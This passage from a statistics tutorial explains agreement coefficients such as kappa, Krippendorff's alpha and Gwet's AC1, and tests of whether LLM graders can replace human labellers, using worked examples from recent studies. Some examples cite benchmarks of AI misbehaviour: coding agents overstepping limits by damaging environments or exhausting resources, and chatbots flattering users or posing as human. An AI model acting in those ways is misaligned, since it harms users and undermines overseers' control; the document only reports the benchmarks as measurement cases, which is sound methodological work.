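| Plain kappa | −0.33 |
| Exact matches | 0% |

The grader's extra point does no harm if the shop only wants to know which replies are warmer, but it matters if the shop reports an average score or sends out every reply that scores at least 4. For those uses, the shop should estimate the extra point from the development labels and subtract it.

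The absolute-agreement figure also depends on how much the replies differ from one another. If the labeller had given more varied scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the grader 2, 3, 4 and 5, the same error would have produced a higher ICC of 0.77. It therefore helps to report the average difference between grader and labeller as well, which is one point in both cases.

### Several labellers and missing labels

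Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters when every item has the same number of labels. The observed agreement is the share of pairs of raters who agree, averaged over the items. The expected agreement comes from the pooled labels of all raters. If a share p of them are yes, then

κ_F = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P_e = p² + (1 − p)²

Ana, Ben and Carla split two to one on the tone of all four of the shop's replies. Only one of the three pairs agreed on each reply, so the observed agreement, P_o, is 0.33. They said yes in 7 of 12 labels, so the agreement expected by chance, P_e, is 0.51. This gives a κ_F of −0.37, which is negative because they agreed less often than people guessing at the same rates would.

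Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average difference between two labels on the same item, and D_e is the average difference between two labels drawn from the whole data set. The researcher chooses how to measure the difference, which can be 0 or 1 for unordered categories, the squared distance for numeric scores, or a rank-based version for ordinal scores.

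Alpha can also be computed when some labels are missing, so it suits projects in which each labeller sees only part of the data. An item with three labels contributes three pairs, an item with two contributes one, and an item with only one label is excluded. The formula weights the pairs so that every remaining label counts equally.

When the labels are yes or no and none are missing, alpha and Fleiss' kappa are almost the same. Rao and Callison-Burch give the exact relation for N items and R raters:

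α = κ_F + (1 − κ_F) / (N × R)

With 100 items, three raters and a κ_F of 0.6, alpha is about 0.001 higher than κ_F. Because the difference is noticeable only in tiny samples, such as the shop's 12 labels (where alpha is −0.26), reporting both in a paper adds nothing useful.

### When nearly every label is the same

Agreement can be high even when the coefficient is very low. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to reason to a ruling. The court's reasoning follows four steps, including whether the interference had a basis in law and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students independently judged whether each step was present in the model's response, how comprehensive it was, and how concise the whole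 response was.

The students agreed 97% of the time on whether a step was present, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.14. They scored comprehensiveness from 1 to 5 and were within a point of each other 87% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.09.

The students each judged 240 steps, for a total of 720 labels, and the study's averages and standard deviations imply that only 13 of those labels were "absent". Raters who assigned labels at random at that rate would agree 96.5% of the time, leaving 3.5 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement. The students agreed about half a point more often than chance, which is about 0.14 of that gap.

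The 13 "absent" labels fell on 11 different steps. Only one of the three students marked the step absent on nine of these, and two students did on the other two. When one student marked a step absent, another student agreed in only 4 of 26 comparisons, or 15%. For yes-or-no labels, Fleiss' kappa is the difference between this 15% and the 1.8% expected by chance, divided by the difference between 100% and 1.8%.

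If the students had disagreed on the same number of steps, but half of all the labels had been "absent", kappa would have been about 0.94. The low value also depends on very few labels, and changing one of the 720 can double or halve it. On two steps, two of the three students chose "absent". If the third student had also marked one of those steps "absent", kappa would have been 0.27. If one of the two students had marked it "present" instead, kappa would have been 0.07.

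The same lack of variety in the labels weakens the test of the model graders. Raina and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro judge the responses, and these graders matched the students on 96% to 98% of the steps. A grader that always answered "present" would have matched 98% of the students' individual labels and 99% of their majority labels. The test therefore gives no evidence that any of the three models can spot a missing step.

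On comprehensiveness, the graders had more to distinguish, and their scores agreed with one another better than the students' did, with an alpha of 0.41. But the Spearman correlation between each grader and the students' average was only 0.16 to 0.33. GPT-5.5 scored just 0.01 points below the students on average, but its ranking often differed from theirs. This is the opposite of the grader that is always one point too generous, which gets the order right but the level wrong. The study concludes that the graders are reliable but not a valid substitute for people. On conciseness, however, their alpha was only 0.08, so they were not reliable on that criterion.

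### Is the low value a flaw in kappa?

Raina and colleagues consider the low coefficients a known artefact. They think the students agreed strongly, but almost every label was at the top of the scale, which left little room for agreement beyond chance. Many researchers agree, and statisticians call this pattern the kappa paradox or prevalence paradox. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of how social media users discuss harms from AI, two annotators checked samples from each stage of an automated pipeline and found most items correct. Kappa was 0 wherever one annotator had given every item the same label, so the paper relies on raw agreement and another coefficient instead.

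A good argument for this position is that kappa changes with the mix of items even when the rater's ability stays the same. For example, the fire-safety grader's error rates would give a kappa of 0.82 on a set where half the answers should pass and 0.33 on a set where 1% should. Anyone comparing those two kappas would think they came from different graders.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, defend kappa's dependence on prevalence. Agreement of 80% may be respectable when two raters each say yes half the time. When each says yes 90% of the time, 80% is the lowest agreement possible, because each says no to only 10% of items and they can therefore disagree on at most 20%. They argue that any reasonable measure has to take this into account, and that critics have exaggerated kappa's problems.

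This defence is the stronger one when the purpose is to find out whether raters can tell items apart. A sample with almost no missing steps can't show which students would notice one. A low kappa correctly indicates that the labels contain little evidence of this ability, but it doesn't show that the students lack it.

Dismissing a low kappa as an artefact can hide a real problem. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether coding agents overstep their limits, compared Gemini 3 Flash as a grader with human annotators. Kappa was 0.85 for violations in reading files and 0.37 for instruction following, but −0.01 for damage to the system environment and −0.02 for exhausting resources. The paper attributes the negative values to how rare these violations are, since a few disagreements can then make kappa negative even when raw agreement is high.

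A negative kappa also means that FP × FN is larger than TP × TN. When true negatives make up nearly the whole sample, this can happen only if the raters share few positives or none. For example, two raters who each flag two items out of 100, but never the same item, agree on 96% and have a kappa of −0.02. The grader and the annotators must therefore have flagged mostly different cases. There are too few cases to tell who was right, or whether the pattern would hold in a larger sample, but the grader's raw agreement does not justify using it to detect exhausted resources.

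The remedy is to label more items that are likely to carry the rare label, and to report how often raters agree on that label, as with the 4 comparisons out of 26. Sometimes there is no rare label to report on. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated how well a model had extracted the legal reasoning from court judgments. On one dimension both gave every item a 5, so kappa and the correlations were undefined. Rao and Callison-Burch advise marking such a criterion as not applicable and printing its counts, instead of dropping it or recording a zero.

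### Gwet's AC1

The main alternative for lopsided labels comes from the statistician Kilem Gwet, who set out its justification in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement:

AC1 = (p_o − γ) / (1 − γ), where γ = 2π(1 − π)

Here π is the average of the two raters' yes rates. Gwet assumes that raters are certain about some items and guess on the others, with yes and no equally likely. They can then agree by chance only on items where at least one of them guesses, and they do so on half of those. The share of such items can't be observed, so Gwet estimates it from the balance of the labels as 4π(1 − π), which is 1 when yes and no are equally common and 0 when every label is the same. Chance agreement, γ, is half of this estimate, or 2π(1 − π).

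In the Court of Human Rights study, γ for the presence of steps is 0.035, while the multi-rater version of AC1 is 0.97. AC2 is a weighted version of AC1 for ordered scores. *From Judgments to Issues* prefers it to weighted kappa because the paper's annotators gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5.

AC1's premise is reasonable because the students probably did not guess whether most steps were present, whereas kappa estimates chance agreement as if they had guessed on all 240. AC1 is also steadier than kappa. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) compared a grader's judgements of search results with human judgements across clusters of similar material. In clusters where nearly all the labels were the same, kappa fell towards zero, while AC1 still varied from cluster to cluster. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation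 sets are lopsided by design. On one of them, annotators agreed on 49 of 50 items. The paper reports raw agreement, AC1 and PABAK, which for two labels is 2p_o − 1.

Vach and Gerke object to AC1's formula, which uses 2π(1 − π) to correct for chance agreement. If two raters label independently and each says yes at rate π, this is the probability that they disagree, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. For a given raw agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the labels become more lopsided, even though lopsided labels make agreement easier to reach. In Vach and Gerke's example, two raters each say yes to 90% of items and agree on 80%, the minimum possible at those rates, which gives a kappa of −0.11 and an AC1 of 0.76.

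The rare-label graders from earlier make the problem concrete.

| Grader, with 10 positives in 100 items | Accuracy | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds five positives, no false alarms | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Always says no | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

AC1 gives nearly the same value to a grader that always says no as to one that finds half the positives. This is because Gwet's formula gives a lower estimate of guessing when the labels are more lopsided, even if they are lopsided because a rater said no to everything without reading.

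AC1 is a defensible summary of how often raters give the same label on a particular set of items. When one label dominates, though, AC1 is so close to raw agreement that it adds little. It is a poor choice for testing whether a grader can detect something rare. A high AC1 is also not evidence against a low kappa, because the two coefficients measure different things.

### Where "substantial agreement" comes from

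Researchers often describe kappa values in words, using the scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Values below 0 are "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect".

Landis and Koch introduced the labels to keep their wording consistent when discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients into four classes by their likelihood of having multiple sclerosis. They offered no evidence for the boundaries and called them "clearly arbitrary". The neurologists put 43% of the patients from Winnipeg and 48% of those from New Orleans in the same class. The kappas are about 0.21 and 0.30, so both count as "fair", even though the neurologists disagreed about more than half of the patients in each group.

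No fixed set of bands could work for every test, because kappa depends on prevalence as well as on the raters. The fire-safety grader's agreement would be "almost perfect" on the balanced set and only "fair" on the set where 1% of answers deserve to pass, even though its error rates are the same on both. Agreement can be labelled "substantial" even when a grader misses half of all positives, which is badly misleading if the positives are replies that put someone in danger.

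The bands are even less suitable for AC1, which is usually higher than kappa. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-wrote, nevertheless applied them to AC1, and many others followed. By those bands, the grader that always answers no has "almost perfect" agreement with people. The cut-offs for Krippendorff's alpha, 0.80 for data that researchers can rely on and 0.667 for tentative conclusions, are also conventions. A team is better off deciding what errors it can accept and checking whether the grader stays within those limits.

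### Matching the coefficient to the labels

The form of the labels settles most of the choice, and the purpose of the grader settles the rest.

| Labels | Coefficient | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, two raters | Cohen's kappa | Confusion matrix and both yes rates |
| Pairwise choice | Cohen's kappa | How ties were handled |
| Categories, several raters, no gaps | Fleiss' kappa | Frequency of each label |
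| Any type, several raters, missing labels | Krippendorff's alpha | How differences were measured |
| Ordered scores, such as 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa | Type of weights and average difference |
| Numeric scores whose level matters | ICC for absolute agreement | Average difference and spread of scores |
| Scores used only for ranking | Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau-b | Number of tied scores |
| Yes or no, one label very rare | Cohen's kappa, with raw agreement | Number of rare labels and agreement on them |

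## How disagreement among people limits what a grader's score can show

A kappa of 0.6 between a grader and its labellers could result from mistakes by the grader or by the labellers. The best score a perfect grader could get, called the human ceiling, depends on how noisy the labels are and how many of them the researchers combined.

### Why a grader can agree with people more than they agree with each other

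Suppose each yes-or-no item has a correct answer, and each labeller gets a random 10% of items wrong. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 82% of items (0.9² + 0.1²). A perfect grader agrees with each of them on 90%. The majority vote of three labellers is wrong when at least two of them are wrong, which happens on 2.8% of items, so a perfect grader agrees with the majority on 97.2%.

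| Reference label | Perfect grader | Grader that errs on 10% of items |
|---|---|---|
| One labeller | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| Majority of three | 97.2% | 87.8% |
| Majority of five | 99.1% | 89.3% |

The 82% agreement between two people is therefore well below the ceiling. Combining labels also raises the score of a mediocre grader. A grader that errs on 16% of items still matches the majority label of three people 82% of the time. Two people agree equally often, so the grader looks as good as a person even though it makes 60% more mistakes.

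### The ceiling for numeric scores

Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams and questionnaires, treats each rating as the item's true value plus noise. The reliability of one rater, R₁, is the share of the variation that comes from true values, and it equals the expected correlation between two raters. Averaging k raters divides the noise variance by k, which gives the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of their mean:

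R_k = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

A grader whose scores equalled the true values would correlate with that mean at √R_k. This is higher than R_k because only one side of the comparison contains noise. If the grader's own scores also vary between runs, with reliability R_g, the maximum correlation drops to √(R_k × R_g), as *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) explains.

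SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles, is an example. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, estimated that a single expert's coherence ratings have a reliability of 0.559. Averaging three experts' ratings raises the reliability to 0.792, which puts the ceiling on a grader's correlation with that average at 0.890.

| Experts averaged | Reliability of their mean | Perfect grader's correlation with it | One more expert's correlation with it |
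|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.559 | 0.748 | 0.559 |
| 3 | 0.792 | 0.890 | 0.665 |
| 10 | 0.927 | 0.963 | 0.720 |

The last column is √(R₁ × R_k), the correlation a grader needs to match a person. It can be far below the ceiling. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 raters scored the fluency of language learners. A perfect scorer would correlate with their consensus at 0.99, but a single rater reached only 0.62, so an automatic scorer could beat a person and still fall far short of the ceiling. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) shows that the agreement between two people is generally lower than both the ceiling and the correlation needed to match a person, and that the gaps widen as raters get noisier.

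The correction for attenuation divides an observed correlation by the ceiling to estimate what the correlation would be if the human ratings had no noise. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) used very noisy ratings of how safe places look in images. A single rating had a reliability of 0.138, and the mean of about seven ratings per image had a reliability of 0.525, which puts the ceiling at about 0.72. The automatic scores correlated with the human means at 0.26, little more than a third of the ceiling, so noise in the ratings explains only part of the poor result.

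The formula assumes that raters make independent errors, that all raters are equally noisy, and that the noise is the same on every item. The last assumption is often false for subjective ratings, and *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives a ceiling that allows the noise to vary between items. A simple check is to split the raters at random into two halves, correlate the halves' mean ratings, and apply the Spearman-Brown formula to that correlation. *SCRIBE* (2026) did this and got the same ceilings to within 0.005.

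Neither method can remove an error that all the raters share, because the "true value" in this theory is the average that an unlimited number of similar raters would give, and that average includes the error.

### The argument for replacing a person

Researchers often justify using a grader like this:

1. People agree with one another at a certain level.
2. The grader agrees with people at that level or higher.
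3. Therefore, the grader can replace a person.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had five experts label models' answers on three dimensions. On one of them, the grader's kappa with the experts' combined label was 0.82, and the kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. The grader's agreement was within the experts' range on all three dimensions, and the paper cites this as support for using the grader to score the whole benchmark.

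The conclusion follows only if both agreement figures measure the same thing, the labels capture the right property, and the grader's errors are no worse than a person's, unrelated to that person's errors, and not all in the same direction. Three recent validations show how much the agreement figures alone cannot establish.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots flatter users, pose as human or encourage emotional dependence. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests voice assistants in conversations with several speakers. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models repeat distorted accounts of historical events.

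| Validation | Grader with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 90 responses | 86.7%, kappa 0.71 | 88.9%, kappa 0.76 |
| Huang and colleagues, 180 other responses | 82.2%, kappa 0.65 | 86.7%, kappa 0.73 |
| Xiong and colleagues, 216 responses | 83%, kappa 0.63 | 79%, kappa 0.56 |
| Ortu and colleagues, 30 responses | AC1 0.724 | AC1 0.560 |

#### Do both figures measure the same thing?

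In the historical study, Ortu and colleagues compared the majority of three graders with the majority of five people, but compared the people with each other as individuals. They conclude that the graders are at least as consistent as human annotators, and note that the confidence intervals for the two figures do not overlap. But by the arithmetic above, we should expect a gap even if the graders are no better than a person.

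We can estimate how large that gap should be. The graders' AC1 of 0.724 and their accuracy of 86.2% are compatible only if the two labels were about equally common. In that case, an AC1 of 0.560 means that two people agreed on about 78% of responses. If their errors were independent, each person erred on about 12.6%. A grader with that error rate would match the majority of five people on 86.2% of responses. With only 30 responses, the exact match is luck, but the graders did about as well as one more person would have.

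The study of scientific laws has the same mismatch. A grader as good as an expert should agree with the combined label of five experts more closely than two experts typically agree with each other, but on the dimension described above, the grader's agreement was at the bottom of the human range. Comparing the grader with each expert individually is fairer. Those kappas ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, similar to the kappas between experts, so the study's conclusion may still be right.

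Xiong and colleagues compared graders' agreement with individual people to individual people's agreement with each other, but they measured the first on 458 yes-or-no criteria and the second on only the 340 that at least two people labelled. If the other 118 were easier, the graders had an advantage. The annotators also saw "the judge's textual evidence". If this was the grader's own explanation, it may have swayed them towards its verdict. If it was the transcript the grader worked from, they could not notice anything that was only in the audio.

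Huang and colleagues made the fairest comparison. They had two people label each response and compared the grader, Claude Opus 4.6, with each person on the same responses. In both studies, the grader agreed with people slightly less than people agreed with each other.

#### Are the grader's errors like a person's?

The same data also show how often the grader contradicted two people who agreed. If two people agree on a yes-or-no label, the grader matches both or neither, and if they disagree, it matches exactly one. In the first study, people agreed on 80 of the 90 responses. The grader's 156 matches out of 180 must therefore include 10 from the disputed responses and 146 from the others, so it contradicted both people on 7 of the 80. A grader that matched both people on all 80 would have scored 170 out of 180, or 94.4%, the highest score possible. The actual grader scored about 8 points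 below that maximum and about 2 points below the rate at which people agreed with each other.

The grader matched people much less often on some criteria. For unsolicited flattery, the two people agreed on 18 of 20 responses (90%), but the grader matched only 70% of their labels and contradicted both people on 5 of the 18. Two other graders, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 65%. Twenty responses are too few for a precise estimate.

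A more extreme case comes from *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which studied how models respond when users disagree with them. Graders and people sorted what happened to the model's original claim into four categories. The grader's kappa with an expert was 0.52, almost the same as the 0.54 between two experts, and the paper attributes much of the difficulty to the fine distinctions in the coding scheme. Yet where the two experts agreed, the grader gave their answer only 44.9% of the time. Comparing the kappas alone would miss that the grader often failed on items that people found clear. With only two categories, it matched the experts on 85.2% of the items they agreed about.

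A grader can also make the same mistakes as people. If the grader and the labellers all misread the same 10% of replies in the same way, they agree perfectly but are wrong about those replies. Agreement can then exceed the calculated ceiling, which assumes that errors are independent.

There is good evidence that people and models struggle with the same texts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) drew 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three researchers labelled the texts separately, as did 13 language models and 165 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with one another. The models also disagreed with each other most on the texts that divided people.

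Nakamura and colleagues attribute disagreement to ambiguity in the texts and instructions, and argue that human labels should not automatically be treated as correct when people and models differ. They found that clarifying a vague set of instructions raised agreement among people and between people and models. This makes ambiguity a better explanation than carelessness for many disagreements. But the labels that people and models agree on could still be wrong, since a shared misreading would also produce agreement. GPT-5.5 also helped to draft the instructions, which may have made them easier for models to follow.

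#### Do the errors lean one way?

A grader can agree with labellers as often as they agree with one another and still make one-sided errors, as the fire-safety grader did. Suppose half of the shop's replies deserve to pass. Labellers who wrongly fail 10% of the good replies and wrongly pass 10% of the bad ones will pass 50% overall, which is the correct rate. A grader that is also 90% accurate, but makes errors only by failing good replies, will pass 40%. If the grader and the labellers all make their errors independently, the grader will agree with each labeller on 82% of replies, the same rate at which the labellers agree with one another.

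Only the pass rates show the difference. In Xiong and colleagues' study, the grader passed 60.2% of criteria and people passed 61.9%. A tendency to be strict or lenient also does more harm in a grader than in a labeller. Ben's strictness affects only the replies he judges, and Ana or Carla may offset it, but a strict grader that replaces all three is strict about every reply.

### The alternative annotator test

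Instead of comparing two agreement figures by eye, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test. It needs at least three labellers and a record of who gave each label, and they recommend 50 to 100 items. The steps are:

1. Set one labeller aside, for example Ana.
2. For each item, calculate how closely Ana's label matches those of the remaining labellers, and do the same for the grader.
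3. Count the share of items on which the grader matches them at least as well as Ana does, and the share on which Ana matches them at least as well as the grader does. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the grader's share is significantly greater than Ana's share minus a margin, ε, which allows for the grader's lower cost.
5. Repeat this for every labeller, correcting for the number of tests.
6. Pass the grader if it beats at least half of the labellers.

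Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. With plain prompts, at least one model passed on eight datasets, but none passed on SummEval or MT-Bench. Adding four worked examples to the prompt often helped, and three graders then passed on a sample from SummEval.

The outcome depends largely on the margin, ε. With ε above 0.3, nearly every model passed on every dataset, and with ε below 0.05, nearly every model failed. The recommended values are 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost more. The test is therefore most lenient when a model is compared with experts, whose judgement is the most valuable.

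A bad grader can pass if the labellers disagree so much that they predict one another's answers no better than it does. The shop's grader tracked exclamation marks and matched the majority on one reply in four. Yet on tone, it ties with Ana on three replies and beats her on the fourth, and it ties with Ben and Carla on all four. If the same pattern continued over 100 replies, the grader would pass with any positive margin.

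Noisy labels can make the test easier to pass when the labels are yes-or-no and the test uses the margin for experts. Calderon and colleagues expect the opposite, because noise makes it difficult to tell who matches the others better. Suppose three labellers and a grader all label 100 items by flipping coins. On about a quarter of the items, either the grader or the labeller set aside will match the other two better, and each will do so about equally often. The difference between the shares of items on which each does better has an expected value of zero and a standard error of 0.05. A margin of 0.2 is four standard errors, so the grader will almost always pass.

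A grader's score can also mislead when people give most items the same label. On SummEval, a small model from Mistral did best on the test's measure for comparing graders, although its scores correlated least with the experts', at 0.12. The experts gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency with the article, and Mistral's model also gave mostly top scores. The other models gave the top score only about 30% of the time. Calderon and colleagues advise testing each criterion separately and suggest weighting the labels when one dominates.

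Trying more graders makes it more likely that one will pass. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the test to 103 criteria for marking students' answers, with about 56 combinations of model and prompt per criterion. At least one combination passed for 87.4% of the criteria, but only 41.87% of the 5,787 attempts passed. With so many attempts, some of the best results were probably due to luck, so a team that picks the best combination should test it again on new labels.

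### A version for changing groups of labellers

Many datasets don't record who gave each label, or use a different group of people for each item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that works in these cases. In each round of a bootstrap, the test picks three human labels for every item drawn and replaces one of them with the grader's label. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha with and without the swap.

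The grader passes if the swap almost never increases disagreement, measured as 1 − α, by more than 10%. If people have an alpha of 0.6, for example, the mixed panel's alpha can fall as low as 0.56. The margin is therefore strict when people agree closely. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2, which would rule out the coin-flippers.

Of the 201 combinations of grader and dataset tested, covering 18 models and 20 datasets, 71 passed (35.3%). Choosing the best prompt for each raised this to 95 (47.3%). Some graders increased the panel's agreement. A grader that passed with 300 items often passed with about 100.

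Passing shows that the grader can take one place in a panel of three, but not that it can grade alone, where no one would outvote its mistakes. Both tests also reward agreement with people, so a grader that shares people's errors has an advantage.

### Judge's Verdict

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, take a different approach and ask whether a grader would stand out in a group of people. Three annotators scored 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing them with reference answers, and 54 language models did the same task. The method has two steps:

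1. Keep only the graders whose scores have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the mean of the three annotators.
2. Calculate each remaining grader's average kappa with the annotators, subtract the average kappa between annotators, and divide by the standard deviation of the annotators' kappas. The result is called z.

A grader with z between −1 and 1 counts as "human-like", and one above 1 as "super-consistent". Of the 54 models, 36 passed the correlation filter and 27 passed both steps, 23 as human-like and four as super-consistent.

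Passing the filter is a little easier than matching a person. The annotators' alpha was 0.79, so by the formulas above, a fourth annotator would correlate with the mean of the three at about 0.85, and a perfect grader would correlate with it at about 0.96. The best model's correlation was 0.88.

The second step is less reliable because its standard deviation comes from only three kappas, one for each pair of the three annotators. The reported results suggest that it is only about 0.025. If the pairs had happened to agree equally well, it would have been close to zero and almost no grader would have counted as human-like. The cut-off also matters, since lowering it to z = −1.96 would count six more models as human-like.

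The human baseline is also unclear. Han and colleagues give the average kappa between annotators as 0.801, but in their results z is zero at a kappa of about 0.78. If the baseline is 0.801, the four super-consistent graders exceed human agreement by at most 0.012.

Super-consistent graders may be more reliable than people, or they may merely miss subtleties. A z above 1 is no reason for suspicion by itself, because a perfect grader agrees with each person more than people agree with one another (90% against 82% in the first example). To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to examine the answers on which the grader and the annotators differ.

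### Two reliable panels that disagree

All of these methods take the human labels as the standard. Narayanan shows how much the results can depend on who did the labelling. The SummEval dataset contains 1,600 summaries, one by each of 16 systems for each of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, rated the same summaries, and Narayanan correlated its scores with the mean ratings of each panel.

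| Dimension | Grader with experts | Grader with crowd | Experts with crowd | One crowdworker with the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The grader would look useful to a research team that compared its scores with the experts' ratings, and worthless to one that compared the same scores with the crowd's. A better grader would not have closed the gap. Across six model sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.053. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the grader did.

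Noise in the crowd's ratings can't explain this, because the crowdworkers agreed with one another. The mean of the five had a reliability of about 0.83, compared with 0.71 to 0.96 for the three experts, depending on the dimension. For coherence, the crowd's ceiling is 0.911, so the correction for attenuation raises the grader's correlation only from 0.030 to 0.033. The correction adjusts only for inconsistency within a panel, so it can't show that the two panels measured different things.

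#### What the ratings varied with

To find out what each panel responded to, Narayanan calculated η², the share of the variation in scores that a grouping accounts for. The system that wrote the summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores and 32% to 45% in the grader's, but only about 1% in the crowd's, no more than expected by chance. The article being summarized accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's scores, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

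The crowdworkers were therefore responding partly to something that all 16 summaries of an article shared. Their ratings, however reliable, are no use for ranking the systems, which is the benchmark's purpose. This check needs no second panel, so anyone who plans to compare systems can run it on their own labels. But passing it is not enough, because labels can differ between systems for the wrong reason, such as length.

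Narayanan rules out some explanations for the gap. The crowdworkers' ratings were almost unrelated to the length of the summaries. Crowdworkers tended to give a summary similar scores on all four dimensions, but they weren't measuring general quality, since their overall scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the experts' overall scores.

A clerical error could produce the same pattern. If someone had attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the same article, the ratings would still agree with one another and vary by article, but would be unrelated to the system, the length and the experts' scores. There is no direct evidence of such an error, but Narayanan's checks of the data, which reproduce published values of Krippendorff's alpha, could not reveal one.

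#### The experts saw each other's scores

The panels also worked under different conditions. The crowdworkers rated the summaries once, without seeing anyone else's ratings. The experts rated them twice, and in the second round they could see each other's first-round scores. Their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowdworkers' alpha was 0.49, so before the experts saw each other's scores, they agreed less than the crowdworkers did.

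This violates the assumption of independent errors, so the experts' reliability and their ceiling of 0.890 are probably too high. It also affects the comparison with a single person. One expert correlated with the other two at 0.76 on average, well above the grader's 0.55, but the grader had not seen anyone's scores.

The experts saw each other's scores, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the panels. It would make the experts agree more with one another, but it would not obviously make them agree more with a grader that saw none of the scores, or make their ratings depend on which system wrote the summary. But the panels differed in people and procedure, and Narayanan does not claim to know which mattered. The study also does not show that the experts were right.

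The result comes from one dataset, one family of models and one prompt for each dimension. Few other datasets would allow the same test. Narayanan examined 13 datasets used to validate graders, and only SummEval had both separate ratings from two panels for the same individual outputs and a record of which system produced each one.

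## Whether a rater gives the same answer twice

When two labellers disagree about a reply, they may want different things from it, or one of them may have made a mistake. The shop can't tell which from a single round of labels, but it can find out by asking each labeller about the same reply again. If Ben says no to the kettle reply's tone every time, he has a standard that the reply fails, but if he says yes a week later, his first answer was closer to a guess.

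The usual agreement coefficients can measure this self-consistency, with two occasions in place of two raters.

### Repeating items for people

A labeller who remembers an earlier answer may give it again, so repeated items need to be spaced out and disguised, for example by changing their order. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported labellers' agreement with themselves. Most of those that gave the time between repeats had repeated the items within one session. Two compared several intervals, ranging from minutes to a month, and both found that consistency fell as the interval grew.

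Abercrombie and colleagues then asked 16 crowdworkers to label 200 items twice, two weeks apart. They chose items that had divided earlier labellers.

| Question | Same person agrees | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does a word such as "it" refer to anything? | 80.5% | 76.2% |
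| All four | 74.2% | 66.7% |

People changed about a quarter of their own answers, which puts the disagreement between them in a different light. Suppose one labeller says yes to a certain reply with probability p, another says yes with probability q, and every label is an independent draw. The first repeats a label with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the second with probability q² + (1 − q)². They agree with each other with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). It follows that

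average self-agreement − agreement with each other = (p − q)²

The gap therefore comes only from lasting differences between the two people. The crowdworkers disagreed with one another on 33.3% of items and with their own earlier answers on 25.8%, a gap of 7.5 points, so most of the disagreement would have remained even if they had all had the same standards. The gap was widest, at 14 points, for whether one sentence follows from another, which many researchers regard as an objective question.

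### Combining the two kinds of agreement

Abercrombie and colleagues propose reading self-consistency and inter-rater agreement together. The table below adapts their scheme and adds what to do in each case.

| | Raters agree with one another | Raters disagree with one another |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters repeat their answers** | The question is clear, or everyone makes the same mistake. A few labels per item are enough. | Raters have different standards. Clarify the question, or report how the answers split. |
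| **Raters change their answers** | This should be rare. Check whether something changed between the two occasions, such as the instructions. | The item is hard or vague, or the raters are careless. Collect more labels per item. |

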